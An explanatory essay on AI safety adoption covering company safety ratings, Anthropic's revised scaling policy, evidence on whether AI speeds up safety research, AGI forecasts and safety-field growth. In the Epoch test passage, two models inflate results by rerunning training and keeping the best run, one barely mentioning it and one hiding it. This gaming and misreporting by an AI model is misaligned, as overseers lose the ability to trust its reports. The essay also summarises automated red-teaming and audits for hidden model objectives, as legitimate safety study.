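The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall result and the two areas most closely related to the adoption of safety methods. On the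 overall scale, 4.0 is an A and 4.3 is an A+.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

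The bottom two companies, together with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no published framework at all, nearly three years after Anthropic's.

The index has weaknesses as a measure of adoption. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators have little to do with safety methods. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

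Google DeepMind came third even though Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were among the weaker ones in FAR.AI's tests, so a high rank doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The gap between the top three and the bottom three companies is large enough to take seriously, but the order of companies with similar scores means very little.

### When developers change their minds

Developers can also drop safety practices they have adopted. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge after two years and five months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral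 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting the policy. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. For the third, it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

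The first reason is convincing, given how uncertain the evaluations are. The third is less convincing, because the pledge was meant for exactly the situation in which adequate safeguards weren't available. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

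Anthropic withdrew a promise about future models but kept the classifiers it had introduced in May 2025. Those classifiers exist partly because the old policy required them. If companies hold themselves to looser standards, they could take much longer to adopt the next safeguard that costs money and doesn't improve the product.

Companies can also stop using a method without announcing it. A year after Anthropic's bioweapons trial with Claude Opus 4, the index found that none of the nine companies had run a similar trial on the flagship model it assessed. One likely reason, based on Anthropic's explanation of its new policy, is that a long laboratory study may not finish until more powerful models are available.

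## Whether AI assistance speeds up safety research

Safety researchers study models that change every few months, and many hope AI will take over part of the work. AI can already write code, run experiments and search for flaws. The time this saves depends on what people still have to do themselves.

### The work that AI leaves for people

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that making one part of a job faster does little for the whole if the rest stays slow. The formula that now bears his name is

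speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. The unassisted work's share of the total time rises from 20% to 71%.

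| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula holds only if researchers keep the same mix of tasks, but people tend to do more of whatever becomes faster. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to allow for this, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half their time, and every result needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means researchers are replacing other work with code, or much of the new code is less valuable. A common economic model that allows some replacement gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

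Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Another reason for caution is that one reader's team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

### Tests on safety problems

The clearest success so far is in red-teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal red team whose findings were more substantial than those from the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal with an automated system.

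The comparison used eight questions from bounties that ran between April and September 2026, and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is a strong result against a serious baseline, though Anthropic judged it itself and has not yet published the details. The times also don't measure effort, since people who enter a bounty presumably fit it around other work. And after a flaw is found, somebody must still repair the classifier without making it refuse more ordinary requests.

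AI has written explanations of model components since 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied GPT-4 to all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text along with each neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Human contractors' explanations for a sample of neurons scored somewhat higher, but still poorly.

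AI clearly made it faster to explain 300,000 neurons, a task nobody would do by hand. But most of its explanations were bad, partly because so many neurons have no single meaning. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research orientation and propose guardrails for it.

Auditing agents can be compared with people more directly, because in 2025 Anthropic gave its agents a task that human teams had already attempted, finding a model's hidden objective. Three of the four human teams had succeeded. A single agent succeeded in about 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The agents did worse than people, but a company can run them on every new model, which would be hard to do with teams of researchers.

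In the most ambitious experiment, an Anthropic project, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong generalisation, an open alignment problem in which a strong model learns from a weaker teacher. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%, which cost about $18,000.

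That is a large improvement, but the experiment used small models, and the agents' best method gave no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class the experiment as a verifiable task because a computer could score every attempt. The agents could try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raised the score. The human researchers they were compared with also had only a week, which is a short time.

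Some of Anthropic's other safety goals show what work remains despite this kind of automation. The company postponed one study, on how it could work under extreme security, from May to September 2026 because it wanted the staff for other security work. When it reported the study broadly complete, it said it had not focused on the corresponding physical controls. It also tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

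### What has happened to AI research in general

There is more evidence about AI research as a whole, and it conflicts. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main estimate, which is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

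METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But other reasonable analyses of the index give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

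Individual researchers must be gaining much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
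3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but Cotra considers the figure very uncertain. Staff can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

If Cotra is right, making labour ten times faster only doubles the pace of research whose experiments need a lot of computing. Some safety research needs far less, so a theorist who proves things about small networks could benefit more from the faster labour, provided somebody can tell whether the results matter.

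Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Amdahl's formula would predict this if writing code was never the slow part. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks or the company uses "significant" in a strict sense.

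Tests of agents working alone are easier to interpret. On CORE-Bench, an agent receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate was roughly 20% in 2024, and the benchmark was saturated fifteen months later.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

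Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best one. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still did not fully match it, so carrying out the idea was also hard.

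Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could carry out whole research projects. They gave it the central question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional GPU credit and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

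The two agents did all of the engineering without help but showed poor judgement. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

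Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly every failure, so the particular model and software were probably not to blame. AI's limits may not last long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch's own work, including planning research projects. An earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job there had failed on every task.

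### Does safety gain as much as capabilities?

One side of this dispute expects safety research to accelerate along with capability research, because both consist largely of coding, running experiments and analysing results. OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. Safety research might even speed up more than capability research, since it has only hundreds of full-time researchers and AI labour could quickly multiply that workforce.

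Others think safety results are harder to check than capability results. A capability researcher can usually see whether a new method raises a score, but a safety researcher may want to know how a model will behave in situations that no test reproduces, or when it has a reason to deceive. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work that raises a measurable number from conceptual work, which people have to judge by argument. He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to hand over to AI safely.

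A small change to Amdahl's formula shows why this matters. Let c be the time people spend checking AI's work, as a share of the original working time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster and checking its output takes 2% of the original time, the work as a whole goes 3.3 times faster. If checking takes 30%, the work goes only 1.7 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to just 2, while halving the checking time would raise it to 2.3. Nobody has measured the share of work AI can speed up or the time checking takes for either kind of research, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

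Epoch's test suggests that c could be large, because people had to check every result in the models' write-ups. Capability researchers tend to discover a false result when the next model fails to improve, but a false result about safety might go unnoticed until a model does harm. Checking also requires experienced people, who are already in short supply, so a large number of plausible drafts could make the shortage worse.

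But some capability research is also hard to check. The agents in Epoch's test failed at a capability problem with a clear score, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. AI's lack of judgement therefore slows both kinds of research, and it puts safety at a disadvantage only if a larger share of safety research depends on judgement.

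Direct comparisons are scarce. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises one person's trials, in which AI did an estimated 3 to 12 months of useful work on software projects with easily checked results. In attempts to automate safety research, the AI made bad decisions and skipped steps. This evidence is second-hand and rests on one person's estimates, but it is consistent with the larger experiments.

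For well-specified tasks, the evidence favours the first side. In both red-teaming and the weak-to-strong experiment, AI outperformed people at safety work that has a reliable score, and nothing suggests that it helps less with such work than with comparable capability work. The risk is that the score is a bad one. The early measure for sparse autoencoders was, and agents could have made the same mistake in a week.

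There is little evidence that AI speeds up safety research by much on open-ended tasks. Sceptics are probably right that this holds back safety more than capabilities, since questions such as whether an explanation of a network is faithful still have no accepted test. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could outpace safety measures, and it plans to publish policy options for the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

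The balance also depends on how companies use their AI labour. A developer could offset part of the disadvantage by running more agents on safety problems and paying more people to check the results. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

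## Growth rates set against forecasts of transformative AI

Growth that would be fast for an ordinary science may be too slow for AI safety, because safety methods need to work before AI becomes powerful enough to make a failure irreversible. A common stand-in for that deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a change is hard to date exactly, so most forecasters predict narrower milestones, which differ a lot.

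### What forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May of that year. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined this as AI on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is demanding because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date at which AGI is reached.

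The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses an earlier milestone. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also forecasts when AI could automate all white-collar work.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about AI that can fully train its own successor.

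| Who | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| US adults | August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
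| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human research teams | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that condition, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and even odds by 2050. Multiplying 25% by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and the same adjustment moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s.

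But the same experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. That chance is well above the 20% for AGI, so some of the panel must expect AI to transform society before it can match good professionals at everything.

Anthropic's staff and founders see unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but they work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues have no product to sell, but their forecasts change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace the best research teams before 2029, and by November all the group's forecasters thought this would probably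 happen in 2027. The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even under the group's most aggressive model, an AI-driven acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance of happening. One report about one company therefore brought the forecast forward by a year or more, and another could push it back.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

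Todd's forecasts were among those that predicted faster progress, but several were still much too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were closer but still far off, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

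Todd's scoring is biased because he did it in October, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but could not yet be confirmed as too high. For example, his own prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies looked too optimistic but wasn't yet a confirmed miss. The forecasting errors in mathematics are much too large for this bias to explain.

Forecasters were also right about some things, including that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment so far. They underestimated AI's performance in tests more than its effect on the economy. The AGI question falls between the two, since it is about ability but covers every office job. The panel's median is therefore probably too late, especially as the survey closed before the mathematical results and METR's report, but the record doesn't show by how many years.

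### Extrapolating the headcount

If the roughly 600 technical FTEs of 2025 grow by 21% a year, the fitted rate, their number reaches

600 × 1.21⁵ ≈ 1,560

in 2030. The faster estimate of 35% a year gives 600 × 1.35⁵ ≈ 2,700.

The total amount of work done before the deadline matters more than the number of people employed when it arrives. If the headcount starts at N and multiplies by g each year, the person-years of work over the next T years come to

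W = N × (g^T − 1) / ln g

The table shows the results of both formulas for an early date from Lifland and colleagues, for 2030, and for the dates by which the expert panel gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving.

| Deadline | FTEs at 21% | FTEs at 35% | Person-years at 21% | Person-years at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 880 | 1,090 | 1,460 | 1,640 |
| 2030 | 1,560 | 2,700 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
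| 2039 | 8,700 | 40,000 | 42,000 | 130,000 |
| 2050 | 70,000 | 1.1 million | 370,000 | 3.6 million |

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, growing at 35% a year instead of 21% adds only about an eighth to the total work done by then, because most of the people who will do it are already in the field and many newcomers would not finish their training in time. For arrival in 2030, the faster rate adds about 40%, and for 2039 it triples the total.

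The bottom row is unrealistic. No research field grows by 35% a year for 25 years, and 1.1 million safety researchers would need employers, supervisors and useful work. Still, if AGI is 25 years away, even a much slower growth rate would produce a large field.

Safety's share of conference papers gives absurd results much sooner. At the three main conferences it has doubled about every 1.5 years and stood at 8.3% in 2026. To reach 100% it would have to multiply by 12, which takes

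1.5 × log₂(100 / 8.3) ≈ 5.4 years

By 2032, every paper at these conferences would be about AI safety, and soon afterwards more than every paper would be.

Safety's share has to level off eventually, and its growth already seems to be slowing. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, then grew by 46% and 37% in the next two years, though the last figure doesn't include NeurIPS. These data don't show where it will level off, because shares usually follow an S-shaped curve, and the early part of such a curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is 15% or 50%.

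### If AI safety takes as long as bioethics

American bioethics took 15 years to go from its first major institute to required courses in 84% of medical schools. If AI safety is dated from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, the same 15 years end in 2031.

That is about four years too late if AI takes over AI research in 2027. The field would then be 11 years old. Bioethics at that age had its main textbook, but few hospitals had an ethics committee. Developers would have to rely on a small number of specialists, since most engineers building the systems would never have studied safety. If AGI arrives in 2050, the field would have 19 years to spare, enough to train a generation of engineers and replace the first textbooks.

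The comparison again depends on the starting date. If the 15 years start in 2023, when the British and American safety institutes were announced, they end in 2038, just before the experts' 25% date. If they start with the first institute of any kind, MIRI, which turned to safety around 2003, they ended in 2018, when the field did not yet have even a widely taken course. By that measure, AI safety has already matured more slowly than bioethics.

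Near-universal teaching may also be the wrong target. Bioethics had to reach thousands of hospitals, whereas about a dozen companies train the most capable models. If those companies adopt a good method, it doesn't matter much whether the average computer science student has heard of it.

### Is the growth fast enough?

Capability research is growing too, which is the simplest reason to think safety research isn't growing fast enough. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. Many of those people work in sales or support, and OpenAI is one of the industry's most successful companies, so the number of capability researchers across the industry has surely grown more slowly. One rough estimate is 30–40% a year. Even at that rate, a safety field that grows by 35% a year only keeps its present small share of the total.

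Lifland and colleagues go further, arguing that companies are not on track to align the AI researchers they may build next year. They want the industry to pause and then an international agreement to follow. Dario Amodei doesn't support a pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He has some credibility on this because his company, Anthropic, would lose money by slowing down. Critics are less generous, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

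Optimists reply that a few thousand capable people can solve a major technical problem if they concentrate on it. The 2016 paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves had about 1,000 authors. At either growth rate, AI safety would have more than 1,000 full-time researchers by 2030. The headcount also leaves out the outsiders who write most safety papers and any research that AI does itself.

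This comparison is limited because Einstein's theory predicted the signal the physicists were looking for, and they could calculate how sensitive their instrument had to be. AI safety researchers mostly lack such a precise target, and even robustness, which is well defined, remains unsolved. Past projects also give no useful estimate of how many people are required, because the number has ranged from one person for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme.

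Headcount is a poor measure of progress because a single good idea could make most of the planned work unnecessary, while ten thousand people could spend a decade improving a score that turns out to mean little. The optimists are right that a few thousand people might be enough, but nobody has good evidence that they will be. Hiring too few safety researchers could contribute to a catastrophe, which would be far worse than wasting money and talent by hiring too many, so it makes sense to aim for more than the best guess of how many are needed.

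### A deadline that can move

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption may not hold. Ortutay (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest AI model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the company's security.

With roughly 730 to 810 people in the field in 2026, a six-week delay would add about 90 person-years of technical safety work, but only if no competitor reaches the same level in the meantime. Moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028 would add between 66% and 78% to the total work done since 2025, several times the gain from growing at 35% a year instead of 21%. With a 2030 deadline, an extra year and the faster growth would add about the same amount of work. People who expect transformative AI very soon therefore have good reason to put more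 effort into slowing it down than into recruitment, as MIRI has done.

A delay helps only if safety researchers can use the extra time. They learn most from the newest models, so giving them longer to study a finished model before its release would help more than delaying the training of new models.

Regulation could move the deadline further than a company's own decision could. Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Under such a rule, a slow year for safety research would also delay the next generation of AI, so the field would no longer face a fixed deadline. But regulators would need to determine whether safety had improved enough, and today's evaluations often can't show even whether a model has crossed a threshold.
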